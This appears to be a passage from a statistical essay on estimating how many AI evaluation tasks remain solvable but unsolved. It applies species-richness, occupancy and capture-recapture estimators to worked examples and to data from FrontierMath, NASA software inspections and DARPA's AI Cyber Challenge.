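Sometimes the weighted figure is the one that matters. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, consider a company deciding whether to release some software. They point out that ten defects in an obscure menu can affect fewer users than one on the sign-in screen, so the number of remaining defects is a poor guide to the risk. They instead estimate the chance that the next defect a user encounters is an undiscovered one, by dividing the number of defects reported exactly once by the total number of encounters between test users and defects.

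The upper bound that the paper calls conservative holds only on average. In the paper's simulation of 20 equally common defects, the bound averaged 29.3% after 25 reports, and the true chance averaged 27.7%. The bound was at least as high as the true chance in only 53% of individual simulations after 25 reports, and in 89% after 100. Someone who needs a limit that is rarely exceeded would have to add a margin.

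The data must also record how many users encountered each defect. If a bug tracker keeps only one entry per defect, every defect appears exactly once, so the estimate would be 100%. Some defects also block access to others. The paper argues that this doesn't matter for the current version, since nobody can reach a blocked defect without first encountering the one that blocks it. But fixing the blocking defect makes any defects behind it reachable, and the company then needs new reports.

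For an AI model, the equivalent question is how likely the next user is to make it do something that no tester has seen. A handful of expert teams can't answer that, because they aren't a sample of its users.

### Trying to improve on Good-Turing

Böhme, who brought these methods to fuzzing, later looked for a more accurate estimator with Seongmin Lee. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, show that f1/t is only the first term of an exact formula. For a table with five teams, the formula is

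expected new tasks = f1/5 − f2/10 + f3/10 − f4/5 + f5 − Σ pᵢ⁶

where the counts stand for their expected values. Each count is divided by the number of ways to choose that many teams out of five. Only the last term can't be calculated from the counts, and it shrinks exponentially as the sample grows. That is the reason for the paper's title.

Five teams are far too few for the later terms to help. In the example, the first term alone gives 2.6, close to the correct 2.4, but the terms with counts add up to 2.6 − 0.5 + 0.9 − 3.2 + 13 = 12.8. Subtracting the formula's last term, which has no count, would bring this down to 2.3, but an evaluator wouldn't know that the term is 10.5. It comes almost entirely from the easy tasks, because 0.8⁶ is still 0.26. With 50 teams, the last term would be less than 0.001.

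Lee and Böhme found that the full sum varies too much to be practical, even on large samples. Equivalent ways of writing the formula lead to different estimators, so they used a genetic algorithm to search for one with a low expected squared error on the sample at hand. They tested this method on six distributions, mostly with 200 classes. When there were at least as many draws as classes, the new estimators beat Good-Turing in over 96% of runs, or over 93% according to the version of the paper published in 2025. Their mean squared error was about 80% of Good-Turing's.

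A 20% cut in squared error reduces the typical error by only about 11%. The algorithm also uses the Good-Turing and Chao estimates to evaluate its candidates, so it depends on the methods it is meant to improve on. With half as many draws as classes, its average error on the most uneven distribution was 3% higher than Good-Turing's. For a table with a few teams, f1/t is good enough, and chance variation in what the next team solves matters far more than the choice of estimator.

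### Several more teams

In the early 1940s, the naturalist Alexander Corbet came back from two years of trapping butterflies in Malaya and asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he would find if he returned. I. J. Good and George Toulmin published a general answer in 1956.

Suppose a task gets λ solves on average from the first t teams, and that the number of solves follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events. If r × t more teams take part, the chance that the first group all fail and someone in the second group succeeds is

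e^(−λ) × (1 − e^(−rλ)) = e^(−λ) × [rλ − (rλ)²/2! + (rλ)³/3! − …]

The chance of exactly k solves from the first group is e^(−λ)λᵏ/k!, so each term in the expansion corresponds to one of the frequency counts. Adding up over all the tasks gives the Good-Toulmin estimator:

new tasks = r × f1 − r² × f2 + r³ × f3 − …

When r is small, the first term makes up most of the forecast. With one more team in the example, r is 0.2 and the forecast is 2.45, which is even closer to 2.4 than the Good-Turing forecast. With five more teams, r is 1 and the forecast is 13 − 5 + 9 − 16 + 13 = 14, but the true expectation is 9.7.

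The easy tasks cause most of this error. Only about 0.01 of them should still be unsolved after five teams, yet on average they add 3.1 to the sum. The Poisson model works for tasks that teams rarely solve, but it fits badly when nearly every team succeeds. In the extreme case, a task that every team always solves can never be a new solve, but with five teams it still adds one to f5 and therefore one to the forecast. Putting 20 such tasks on the list would raise the forecast from 14 to 34. If there were six teams and the evaluator wanted a forecast for six more, the same 20 tasks would lower it by 20.

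Leaving out the later terms doesn't solve the problem. In the example, the sum is 13 after one term, 8 after two, 17 after three, 1 after four and 14 after five.

When the sample more than doubles, r is greater than 1 and its powers grow quickly. The raw sum is 238 for ten more teams and 9,764 for 20 more, although the list has only 44 unsolved tasks.

Efron and Thisted reduced this instability in their 1976 study of Shakespeare's vocabulary by giving less weight to the later terms. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu developed the idea in *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015) by stopping the sum at a random point and averaging over the possible results. This multiplies the term for fₖ by the chance that the stopping point is k or later. In Efron and Thisted's version, the stopping point is the number of successes in a fixed number of trials, each with success probability 1/(1 + r). With five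 trials and five more teams, the weights are 0.97, 0.81, 0.50, 0.19 and 0.03, and the forecast for the example falls from 14 to 10.4.

Ecologists often use a different method, which Robert Colwell and colleagues described in 2012. It starts from the Chao estimate of the number of hidden tasks, here called h, and treats them all as equally difficult. If tasks share a solve probability p, the expected ratio of f1 to hidden tasks is tp/(1 − p), which means that

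p = f1 / (f1 + t × h)

and m more teams should solve h × [1 − (1 − p)ᵐ] of them. The bias-corrected Chao estimate for the example is 10.4 hidden tasks, so p is 13/(13 + 52) = 0.2. The forecast for five more teams is then 10.4 × (1 − 0.8⁵), or 7.0. Starting from the classical Chao estimate gives 7.9.

| Further teams | True expectation | Good-Turing times number of teams | Raw Good-Toulmin | Smoothed, five trials | Ecologists' curve |
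|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 9.7 | 13.0 | 14.0 | 10.4 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 15.4 | 26.0 | 238 | 17.0 | 9.3 |
| 20 | 20.8 | 52.0 | 9,764 | 24.0 | 10.3 |

The smoothed estimates look best partly by luck. Chance variation in the counts gives them standard errors of about 4 for 5 more teams, 9 for 10 and 18 for 20. The ecologists' curve is steadier, but it can never exceed the Chao estimate it is based on, so its predictions for many more teams are far too low.

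The simple Good-Turing multiple and the ecologists' curve tend to err in opposite directions. Multiplying f1/t by the number of further teams doesn't account for each team leaving fewer unsolved tasks for the next, so the forecast is too high on average. The curve is usually too low when tasks differ in difficulty, for the same reason as the Chao estimate. For five more teams in the example, the two methods give a range of 7 to 13 new tasks, which contains the true 9.7. This range is sensible to report as long as the number of teams no more than doubles.

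Forecasts beyond a doubling are risky even with much larger samples. Eriksson simulated samples of about 1,000 draws from several distributions and built 95% prediction intervals around the smoothed forecasts. For a further sample twice the size of the first, the intervals contained the true number in 48% to 93% of cases, depending on the distribution. For one five times the size, they contained it in fewer than 1% of cases for some distributions. Intervals from Eriksson's own estimator contained it about 95% of the time for nearly every distribution and sample size, but only 78% of the time for a uniform distribution at the longer range. Each draw in these tests was a single item. When each draw is a whole set of items, as with a team's solves, building reliable intervals is still an open problem unless the items are nearly independent.

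### Theorems that a model has not yet named

Li and colleagues extrapolated much further in their study of what language models know. They asked each model 30,000 times to list 20 theorems, and 3,000 times to list 50 human diseases. They checked the theorems against Wikipedia and two mathematical databases, and treated two names as the same theorem if they led to the same page. Then they counted how often each item appeared and applied the smoothed estimator. They call this pipeline KnowSum.

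The estimates changed how some models ranked. ChatGPT-3.5 named 868 theorems and GPT-4o named 702, but their estimated totals were 1,064 and 1,189. Llama 3 70B named 1,777 diseases and had an estimated total of 7,564.

To test the method, the researchers used a half, a third or a quarter of the answers to predict how many new theorems would appear in the rest. They repeated this 100 times with the answers shuffled, and the average predictions were close to the true numbers for all the models they tested. This is good evidence that the method works when the new sample is up to three times the size of the original.

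The published totals, however, extrapolate to 100 times the original sample. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu proved that the range of reliable forecasts grows only with the logarithm of the sample size. Each model produced as many as 600,000 answers about theorems, a number whose natural logarithm is about 13. A factor of 100 is well outside the range that the tests covered, and probably beyond what any method could cover without further assumptions.

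Li and colleagues chose a factor of 100 because the estimates stopped growing at about 80. But if the number of trials in the smoothing stays fixed, the formula levels off for any model, because the weights on the counts approach constant values as the factor increases. With two trials, for example, the estimate of unseen items approaches 2 × f1 − f2, which is the second-order jackknife for a large number of samples. The totals are best read as jackknife estimates, with the weaknesses that Link described.

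The estimates also depend on the prompt. Clearer instructions and longer lists increased both the number of theorems the models named and the estimated totals. A different prompt is like a different pool of teams, and the original answers don't show which theorems it would elicit.

### Prompt fragments that nobody has found

Spangher and colleagues wanted to know how much better a prompt could get. They used the Chao estimator to estimate how many useful prompt fragments exist, such as a request to leave out filler words. Separately, they built a prompt by adding fragments one at a time and fitted a curve to the rising score. They then extended the curve to the estimated total number of fragments to estimate the best possible score.

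They tested the curve on six benchmarks by fitting it to the first few points and predicting the later ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median error was 0.018 for one to three more fragments, 0.020 for four to eight, and 0.029 for nine or more. The worst error was 0.43, from a curve fitted to only five points.

The curve worked less well as an upper limit. Later scores exceeded its estimated maximum 27% of the time, against a target of 5%. The researchers then required the limit to be at least as high as the best score so far, and used only curves with eight or more points. That cut the rate to 2.4% for up to eight more fragments, though it was still 8.9% on one benchmark, IFBench.

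The paper lists five assumptions, and its appendix tests how well several of them hold:

- The sources cover all the fragments of interest. On the question-answering benchmark HotpotQA, the estimated total was 337 fragments when a small model suggested them and 1,061 when a frontier model did.
- How easily a fragment turns up says something about its value. Rare fragments were actually worth more on four of five benchmarks. On HotpotQA, those found once added 0.027 to the score on average, and those found three or more times added 0.004.
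- The fragments are interchangeable draws that would turn up again in new runs. Leaving out one run at a time moved the estimate of 337 to anywhere between 159 and 498.
- The sampled combinations of fragments are typical of the rest. No combination they checked gained more than the sum of its parts.
- The score eventually levels off. The fitted curves force this to happen, so the data can't test it.

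The short-range predictions of the score therefore proved much more reliable than the estimated number of fragments. That number had almost no effect on the limit. On five of the six benchmarks, the corrected limit was the best score the researchers had already seen, which gives all undiscovered fragments a value of zero.

These estimates cover only the researchers' own sampling process, and the jump from 337 to 1,061 shows how much that limit matters. A forecast for the next team has the same limit, since a team with a new source of ideas could do much better than predicted.

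## Testing the tasks that no team solved

The estimates and forecasts so far have relied on the solved tasks. But unlike an ecologist, who cannot examine fish that were never caught, an evaluator can read any unsolved task, check it for errors and try it again. The number of hidden tasks also cannot exceed the number of unsolved tasks, which is 44 in the invented example.

### The occupancy model

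Occupancy models are the obvious tool for a list of known length. In *Estimating Site Occupancy Rates When Detection Probabilities Are Less Than One*, MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues (2002) estimated how many wetlands had a given species of frog or toad when a visitor might fail to hear it. Volunteers heard American toads at 10 of 29 wetlands. The model estimated that toads lived at 49% of the sites, or about 14, based on how often volunteers heard them on repeated visits to those ten.

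For a solve table, each task is a site and each team is a visit. A task is solvable with probability ψ (the Greek letter psi), and each team solves a solvable task with probability p. If k of five teams solved a task, and k is at least 1, the probability of that particular row is

ψ × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁵⁻ᵏ

A row of zeros has two possible explanations. Either the task is solvable and all five teams failed, or it isn't solvable, so its probability is

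ψ(1 − p)⁵ + (1 − ψ)

The likelihood of the whole table is the product over all the rows. The invented example has 56 solved tasks, 179 solves and 44 rows of zeros, which gives

ψ⁵⁶ × p¹⁷⁹ × (1 − p)¹⁰¹ × [ψ(1 − p)⁵ + 1 − ψ]⁴⁴

The values that maximise this are p = 0.635 and ψ = 0.564. For a list of 100 tasks, they give an estimate of 56.4 solvable tasks, the same as the M0 estimate, which didn't use the list.

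The reason is easiest to see by estimating the two probabilities separately, as Karavarsamis and Huggins (2018), in *Two-stage approaches to the analysis of occupancy data II*, do. Let θ be the chance that at least one team solves a task, so θ = ψ[1 − (1 − p)⁵]. The likelihood then splits into two factors:

θ⁵⁶(1 − θ)⁴⁴ × p¹⁷⁹(1 − p)¹⁰¹ / [1 − (1 − p)⁵]⁵⁶

The first factor gives θ = 56/100. The second gives p and depends only on the solved tasks. The estimated number of solvable tasks is 100 × ψ, which equals 56 / [1 − (1 − p)⁵] because the 100 cancels. If the list had 1,000 tasks and the teams had solved the same 56, the estimate would still be 56.4. MacKenzie and colleagues note that an ordinary capture-recapture model applied to the sites with detections would estimate the same quantity.

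With these values, the model gives each unsolved task a 0.8% chance of being solvable. In fact, 24 of the 44 unsolved tasks (55%) are solvable.

The occupancy model can handle tasks that some teams never tried, because the evaluator can leave a missing team's factor out of that task's row. In simulations by MacKenzie and colleagues, losing 10% of the observations at random raised the standard error by 5%, and losing 20% raised it by 11%. Leaving the factor out doesn't help if teams skip tasks because they look hard, since the model doesn't account for why a result is missing.

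The model also counts any solve as proof that a task is solvable. Royle and Link (2006) warn in *Generalized Site Occupancy Models Allowing for False Positive and False Negative Errors* that even a low rate of false detections matters, so the checks for guessing and cheating are just as necessary here.

### When solve probabilities vary

The obvious fix is to let p vary from task to task. In *Estimating Abundance from Repeated Presence–Absence Data or Point Counts*, Royle and Nichols (2003) model one cause of variation: birds are easier to detect at a site with many than at a site with one. If an observer notices each bird with probability r, the chance of detecting at least one of n birds is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. They assume that the number of birds per site follows a Poisson distribution, and they count a site with no birds as unoccupied. When they simulated data from this model, the constant-p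 model underestimated occupancy.

A loose equivalent for tasks is the number of different approaches that would work. Fitted to the invented example, the model gives an r of about 0.5 and an estimate of about 60 solvable tasks. That is a small improvement on 56.4, but the model fits poorly, predicting about 6 tasks with exactly one solver when the table has 13. It also uses the average number of approaches per task to set both the spread of difficulty and the share of impossible tasks, which makes little sense if some tasks are impossible because the answer key is wrong.

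A more flexible distribution might fit better, but it can give unrealistic estimates. When Royle and Nichols replaced the Poisson with a negative binomial, their estimate for wood thrushes rose from 2.2 to 29.7 birds per stop, a figure they considered impossible.

Royle (2006), in *Site Occupancy Models with Heterogeneous Detection Probabilities*, asked whether occupancy models escape Link's problem, in which different distributions predict the same data but different totals. They don't, even though an occupancy survey records the number of sites with no detections, while Link's ecologists can't count the animals they never caught. In the invented example, 14 hidden tasks and 30 impossible ones produce the same 44 zeros as 24 hidden and 20 impossible, and ψ can take whatever value makes the zeros add up to 44.

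Models that are hard to tell apart using the data can give very different estimates. On a survey route with 50 stops, an observer found tree swallows at 29. Three distributions fitted the data about equally well but gave estimates of 33, 39 and 46 occupied stops. Royle also considered a case with five visits, in which 75% of sites were truly occupied and detection probabilities were low and varied. The best-fitting versions of four other models would put the occupied share anywhere from 51% to 91%. With 200 sites, a test would reject the worst of these models, which assumes a constant detection probability, only 27% of the time.

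The disagreement shrank when detection probabilities were higher and less varied. The range was 69% to 79%, with the same true share of 75%. So an occupancy model is fairly safe when few tasks are nearly impossible, but the simpler estimators also do well then.

### Predicting from task features

The list does add information about each unsolved task, such as how long it takes a human. MacKenzie and colleagues allow ψ and p to depend on such features, usually through a logistic curve, in which the log odds change linearly with the feature.

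Suppose the evaluator in the invented example knows that the 40 easy tasks take a human less than an hour and the other 60 take longer. The evaluator can't tell which of those 60 are impossible, but the estimate doesn't require this. The five teams should solve about 16.4 of the 60 longer tasks. Every solvable task in this group has the same solve probability, so the constant-p model is correct. Fitting it gives p = 0.1, so five teams would solve 41% of the solvable tasks in the group, and the estimated number of solvable tasks is 16.4/0.41 = 40. Adding the 40 easy tasks gives 80, which is the true total.

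Real counts would be noisier. If 13 of the longer tasks had one solver and three had two, the estimate for the group would be 44. If two of the tasks with one solver had two instead, the estimate would fall to 31. If two of the tasks with two solvers had only one, it would rise to the ceiling of 60. MacKenzie and colleagues advise caution when p is below 0.15, there are fewer than seven visits, and ψ is estimated to be close to 1, because the model then cannot easily distinguish an absent species from one that nobody noticed.

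The time a human takes to complete a task is probably the best single feature to record. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) used which models solved each task to estimate its difficulty, and found that this estimate was linearly related to the logarithm of human completion time on METR's set of 170 tasks, with an R² of 0.81. That relationship comes from many models of very different ability, so it may be weaker among tasks at the edge of one model's ability.

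Difficulty ratings by people can also track how hard tasks are for models. On competition mathematics, Epoch AI found that several models scored above 95% at each difficulty rating from 2 to 5, while the best score at rating 6 was GPT-5's 69%.

An evaluator can test these relationships only on tasks that somebody has solved. When Liu and colleagues used the hacking benchmark Cybench, they left out the tasks that no model had solved, because failures alone gave unreliable estimates of difficulty. If the unsolved tasks are of a different kind, a curve fitted to the solved ones can be badly wrong for them.

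The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad is a small example. According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO*, the five problems that AI systems solved were no harder than ones they could already do, and the sixth was much harder than anything any system had solved. Those five successes are very little evidence about whether AI systems could solve the sixth problem.

Ratings can also overstate a task's difficulty. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a problem in the hardest tier that no model had solved before GPT-5.4 Pro. The model had apparently found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. The author's estimate of the difficulty was reasonable for the intended solution, but not for the one the model used.

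For research problems, the features themselves are guesses. Contributors to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collection of open problems estimate how many mathematicians have seriously tried each one and how long the best-placed expert would need to solve it, which ranges from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years. Nobody can calibrate these guesses until a fair number of the problems have been solved.

Partial progress is more direct evidence because it comes from the model under test. Epoch AI describes a hypothetical problem that needs ten steps, each of which GPT-5 gets right half the time. One attempt has a 1/1,024 chance of success, and 709 attempts give an even chance of at least one solve. If transcripts showed that about half the attempts got past the first step, half of those got past the second, and so on, an evaluator could estimate the chance of a full solve without seeing one. But the estimate would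 be too high if the last step needed an idea that the model never has.

### Probing a random sample

The most reliable way to find out whether unsolved tasks are solvable is to pick a few at random and spend far more effort on each than the teams did. The evaluator then uses the result to estimate the share of solvable tasks among the rest.

Epoch AI ran a small test of this kind in 2025. Its pooled runs had left 125 of 290 FrontierMath problems unsolved. It drew ten of the 125 at random and ran GPT-5 on each another 100 times, but GPT-5 solved none of them.

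For now, call a problem solvable if those 100 runs would be certain to solve it. If 31 of the 125 problems were solvable, ten random draws would miss all of them 5.1% of the time. If 32 were solvable, the chance would be 4.6%. The 95% upper limit is therefore 31 problems, or about a quarter of the 125. Epoch AI concluded that there was no gold mine of problems that GPT-5 could get right with 100 more chances, but this limit allows for as many as 31, which would be quite a few.

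A tighter limit takes many more probes:

| Random probes, all failures | Solvable problems still possible among the 125 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 31 |
| 25 | 12 |
| 43 | 6 |
| 97 | 1 |
| 119 | 0 |

Lowering the upper limit on solvable problems to a tenth of the unsolved ones takes 25 probes, and lowering it to a twentieth takes 43. An evaluator would have to probe nearly the whole list to be 95% confident that none of the unsolved problems are solvable.

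These limits assume that a probe solves every solvable problem it tries. If a single run has a 3% chance of solving a problem, 100 runs will solve it about 95% of the time, so the assumption is nearly right for such problems. But 100 runs would solve the ten-step problem described above only 9% of the time, and ten such problems would all remain unsolved 38% of the time. So Epoch AI's result is compatible with all 125 being problems of that kind, which Epoch AI says it would still want to count as within reach. If a probe solves only half of the solvable problems it tries, the limit from ten failures roughly doubles, to about half the list.

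An evaluator can measure how often probes miss solvable tasks by including some tasks that exactly one team solved, without telling the people doing the probing. If those people solve nine out of ten of these tasks, the probe is probably strong enough for hidden tasks of similar difficulty. Many hidden tasks may be harder, so this success rate is optimistic.

In the invented example, probing would work very well. Each attempt at a hard task succeeds with probability 0.1, so 29 more attempts by teams from the same pool would solve it 95% of the time. Of ten unsolved tasks drawn at random, five or six should be solvable, and the probes should solve about five. Five successes out of ten would give an estimate of 22 hidden tasks among the 44, with an exact 95% interval of 10 to 34, compared with 4 to 44 from the Chao estimate. The probes would take 290 task attempts, compared with 500 for the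 original table.

Evaluators have to probe a random sample of the unsolved tasks. Probing the most promising ones is a good way to find new solves but reveals little about the others. One compromise is to group the unsolved tasks by how long they take humans, probe a random few from each group, and scale up each group's result separately.

The result also applies only to the effort spent. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five AI systems 68 mathematical problems that were open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the other four solved none. By late October, Epoch AI (2026) listed 17 of the 68 as solved, with or without AI. It would therefore have been a mistake to assume that no one could solve the 66 or so problems the systems had failed to solve, though the later solutions don't show that the five systems could have solved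 all 17.

### Checking for broken tasks

It's worth reading the task and the failed answers before paying for hundreds of extra attempts. Epoch AI found errors in two problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier. One had a faulty grader, and regrading showed that five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 had solved the problem, according to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. The other was misstated, and two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it after Epoch AI corrected it.

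The same turned out to be true on a much larger scale in May 2026, when Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out in June, and *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (Epoch AI, 2026) puts the share with errors at 42%. Epoch AI corrected 123 problems in the first three tiers and removed five. In its 2025 analysis, it had allowed for an error rate of 10%, which it thought was conservative.

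The limit of 31 from the ten failed probes still holds for the problems as they were written, because a problem with a wrong answer key counts as unsolvable however good the model is. But it doesn't carry over to the corrected list, since some of the 125 may have become easy once the answer key was right. An evaluator should therefore audit the sampled tasks and repair any faulty ones before probing them.

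### Planting solvable tasks

An evaluator can test the teams instead of the unsolved tasks, by adding tasks that are known to be solvable. This is Mills's error seeding, with tasks in place of program errors. Suppose the evaluator hides 20 solvable tasks among the 100 in the invented example, and the five teams together solve 14 of them, or 70%. If the 56 original tasks they solved are also 70% of the solvable tasks on the original list, that list has 56/0.7, or 80, solvable tasks.

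That works only if the planted tasks are as hard to solve as the natural ones. The objection that planted errors are too easy to find came from the software researcher John Musa and colleagues, according to Briand and colleagues. The result depends heavily on the mix:

| Planted tasks that are easy | Planted tasks solved, out of 20 | Estimated total (truth 80) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20.0 | 56 |
| Three quarters | 17.0 | 66 |
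| Half | 14.1 | 79 |
| One quarter | 11.1 | 101, capped at 100 |
| None | 8.2 | 137, capped at 100 |

Musa's objection probably applies even more strongly to AI tasks. To know that a model can solve a task, someone usually has to get the model to solve it, which is far more likely with an easy task. An evaluator could partly correct for this by running the model 50 times on each of a large set of spare tasks and planting only those it solved once or twice. The planted tasks would then be hard, but not necessarily as hard as the hidden ones, and the evaluator would need spare tasks that the teams have never seen.

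Planting tasks is more useful for showing that the teams missed something than for estimating how much they missed. If the teams miss six of 20 planted tasks, they have certainly not found everything the model can do, whatever the right multiplier is. If they solve all 20, the planted tasks may just have been too easy. Planted faults can also provide a known total for testing the other estimators, as planted vulnerabilities did in a DARPA software contest.

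## How accurate the estimators were where the true number was known

Testing the estimators on real data requires a set of things to find, several people or systems that searched for them separately, and an independent count of the total. Most such tests come from software inspection, but a 2025 hacking contest between AI systems is closer to elicitation.

### The NASA inspections

In 1994 and 1995, researchers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center ran experiments on how people read requirements documents, which describe what a program should do. Briand and colleagues knew how many faults each document contained, so they reused the results to test six estimators.

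Two of the four documents were teaching material: a 17-page specification for a cash machine, which contained 29 faults, and a 16-page one for a parking garage, which contained 27. The writers had made these faults by accident, so Musa's objection to planted errors doesn't apply. The other two were real specifications for satellite ground software, and their faults were found later in development. The experimenters modified all four documents for a second round, making eight in total.

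Each document had six to eight readers, all software professionals at NASA, who worked alone and did not meet to compare notes. Briand and colleagues treated every possible group of readers as a separate inspection. Six readers make 15 pairs, for example, and the eight documents together gave 139 pairs, 211 groups of three, 195 groups of four and 113 groups of five. For each group, they compared the estimated number of faults with the true number.

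The same people appear in many of these groups, so 195 groups of four contain much less information than 195 separate inspections would. The researchers sensibly used one number per document for their significance tests.

The median estimate was consistently too low. Estimates from pairs of readers were the least accurate. In 27 of the 139 pairs, the two readers had no fault in common, so the Lincoln-Petersen estimator gave no estimate. With three readers, the jackknife was the most accurate, but its median error was still more than 27%. Accuracy improved quickly up to four readers and then levelled off. With four or five readers, the models that allow some faults to be harder to find than others had median errors of 5% to 16%. Briand and colleagues advise against using any of the models with fewer than four readers.

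The invented example behaves in much the same way. These are the second-order jackknife estimates from the unrounded expected counts:

| Teams | Estimated solvable tasks (true total 80) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.0 | −30% |
| 3 | 61.3 | −23% |
| 4 | 66.9 | −16% |
| 5 | 72.9 | −9% |

The errors of 5% to 16% are shares of all the faults, including those the readers had already found, so the percentage error is larger for the faults that remain. Suppose a group finds 20 of 29 faults and the estimated total is 26. That total is about 10% too low, but the estimate of the remaining faults is 6 instead of 9, which is a third too low. An evaluator estimating how many solvable tasks remain unsolved should expect this larger kind of error.

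The true errors may also have been a little larger than the published ones. For the satellite documents, the "true" number was the number of faults noticed by the end of development. If a few went unnoticed, the estimates were even further below the real number.

### Chao or the jackknife

Chao's estimator for unequal faults tended to come closest to the true number at the median, but it sometimes produced absurd results. The worst overestimates in the study, mostly from estimators that Chao derived, were about four times the true number.

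This can happen when there are so few faults. Suppose four readers check a short document, and ten faults are each found by only one reader while one fault is found by two. The classical Chao formula adds 37.5 undiscovered faults. If a second of the four readers had noticed one of those ten faults, the formula would have added only about 15.

With five readers, Chao's estimator gave no estimate about 5% of the time, because no fault had been found by exactly two readers. The jackknife always gave one with four or more readers. Briand and colleagues recommend the jackknife for four readers and either estimator for five, though they prefer the jackknife because it fails less often.

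That preference is weaker evidence against Chao's estimator than it looks. The two estimators didn't differ significantly in accuracy with either four or five readers, though a test on eight documents was unlikely to reveal a modest difference. The bias-corrected form of Chao's estimator would have avoided the failures and should also produce fewer extreme estimates.

The paper also suggests treating Chao's estimate with caution if it is more than about 50% higher than the estimates from other models. In the invented example, the classical Chao estimate of 69.5 is 23% above the M0 estimate of 56.4 and slightly below the second-order jackknife estimate, so it passes this check.

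Once the model allowed for differences between faults, also allowing for differences between readers made the estimates little more accurate. Briand and colleagues think this is because NASA's readers were all experienced, and they expect reader differences to matter more when some readers are trainees. Elicitation teams could easily differ as much as professionals and trainees do.

### Other inspection studies

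Briand and colleagues report that Vander Wiel and Votta had reached nearly the opposite conclusion from simulated inspections. In that simulation, Mt, which assumes that all faults are equally easy to find, beat the jackknife, which severely overestimated the number of faults. The NASA data confirmed that Mt's estimates are usually too low. The jackknife's estimates were sometimes much too high there as well, but Briand and colleagues did not find the severe overestimation seen in the simulation. The real inspections deserve more weight on this point, since a simulation's result depends on the detection probabilities its designers chose.

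Wohlin and colleagues tested their grouping of faults on human readers, but only with spelling and grammar mistakes in a text. They tried one rule that separated mistakes found by more than a chosen percentage of readers from the rest, and another that separated those found by exactly one reader. The estimates were too low without grouping, and grouping sometimes improved them. The researchers set the rules from experience, so an evaluator would have to guess a suitable percentage for AI tasks.

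Wohlin later worked with Runeson on a curve-fitting method that makes no direct use of capture probabilities. It sorts the faults by how many inspectors found each one, from most to fewest, and fits a falling exponential curve to those numbers. The estimated total is the last position where the curve is at least one half. In the invented example, the estimate is 77 and the true total is 80.

But *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method* (Briand, El Emam and Freimut, 1998) shows that the curve can also be badly wrong. In one NASA inspection, the readers found 13 of 15 faults, and at least two readers found each of the 13. The curve fitted these 13 points well (R² = 0.92), but it stayed above one half until the 28th fault.

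One remedy they consider is to use the exponential curve only if f1, f2, f3 and so on never increase, and otherwise to fit a straight line. The invented example doesn't meet this condition, because f2 is 5 and f3 is 9. The rule would therefore replace the exponential curve's good estimate of 77 solvable tasks with a poor estimate of 59 from a straight line with the same cutoff.

Their final procedure chooses between the curve and a capture-recapture model. On four versions of the satellite documents, it was about as accurate as either method alone and produced no extreme estimates. But they designed the improvements partly by looking at the same data, so the procedure might do worse on new inspections.

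By 2004, when Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues reviewed ten years of this research, most evaluations had recommended the jackknife. There was still little evidence on whether using the estimates in real projects improved decisions.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

The closest thing to a solve table with a known answer comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US defence department's research agency. In the 2025 final, seven automated systems searched real open-source software for vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted. According to Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models, and the final lasted about 143 hours.

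The systems in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge found 54 of 63 vulnerabilities, or 86%, and missed nine. The organisers' slides, by Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*, give an earlier total of 70, which put the share found at 77%, and a DARPA podcast repeats the 70. An editor's note on DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) explains that the competition's administrator revised the total to 63 after a further review, while the 54 didn't change. The note doesn't explain why the total fell by seven. Zhang and colleagues mention five challenges that the organisers left out of the scoring because they lacked the necessary test programs, which might account for some of the difference.

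Zhang and colleagues also report how many proofs of a vulnerability counted towards each team's score, leaving out duplicates, and what share were correct. Multiplying the two gives the number of vulnerabilities that each system proved:

| Team | Vulnerabilities proved |
|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 43 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 41 |
| Theori | 34 |
| Trail of Bits | 28 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 28 |
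| Shellphish | 28 |
| Lacrosse | 1 |

The Mt estimate needs only these totals and the union of 54. It comes to 54.1, which implies that the systems had missed almost nothing. The totals may include some real bugs that the organisers hadn't planted, but even if these made up a quarter of every team's finds, the estimate would still be only 55.3.

Mt treats all vulnerabilities as equally hard to find, so it failed here for the same reason as in the invented example.

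Chao's estimator and the jackknife might have done better, but they need the number of vulnerabilities found by exactly one system (f1) and by exactly two (f2). Zhang and colleagues chart which system found which vulnerability, but they don't give these counts or the overlaps between pairs of teams as numbers. To reach 63, the first-order jackknife would need an f1 of 10 or 11, and the classical Chao estimate would need an f1 of about ten and an f2 of five. Those counts are plausible, and tallying the chart would show whether they are right.

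A tally would still have to distinguish the vulnerabilities a system missed from those it had no chance to find. Trail of Bits' system stopped working after the third of the contest's seven phases, and Theori's after the fourth. Team Atlanta's was unavailable for every challenge from the Java project POI, which contained seven of the 63 vulnerabilities. Where a team's system wasn't running, its cells should be blank rather than 0.

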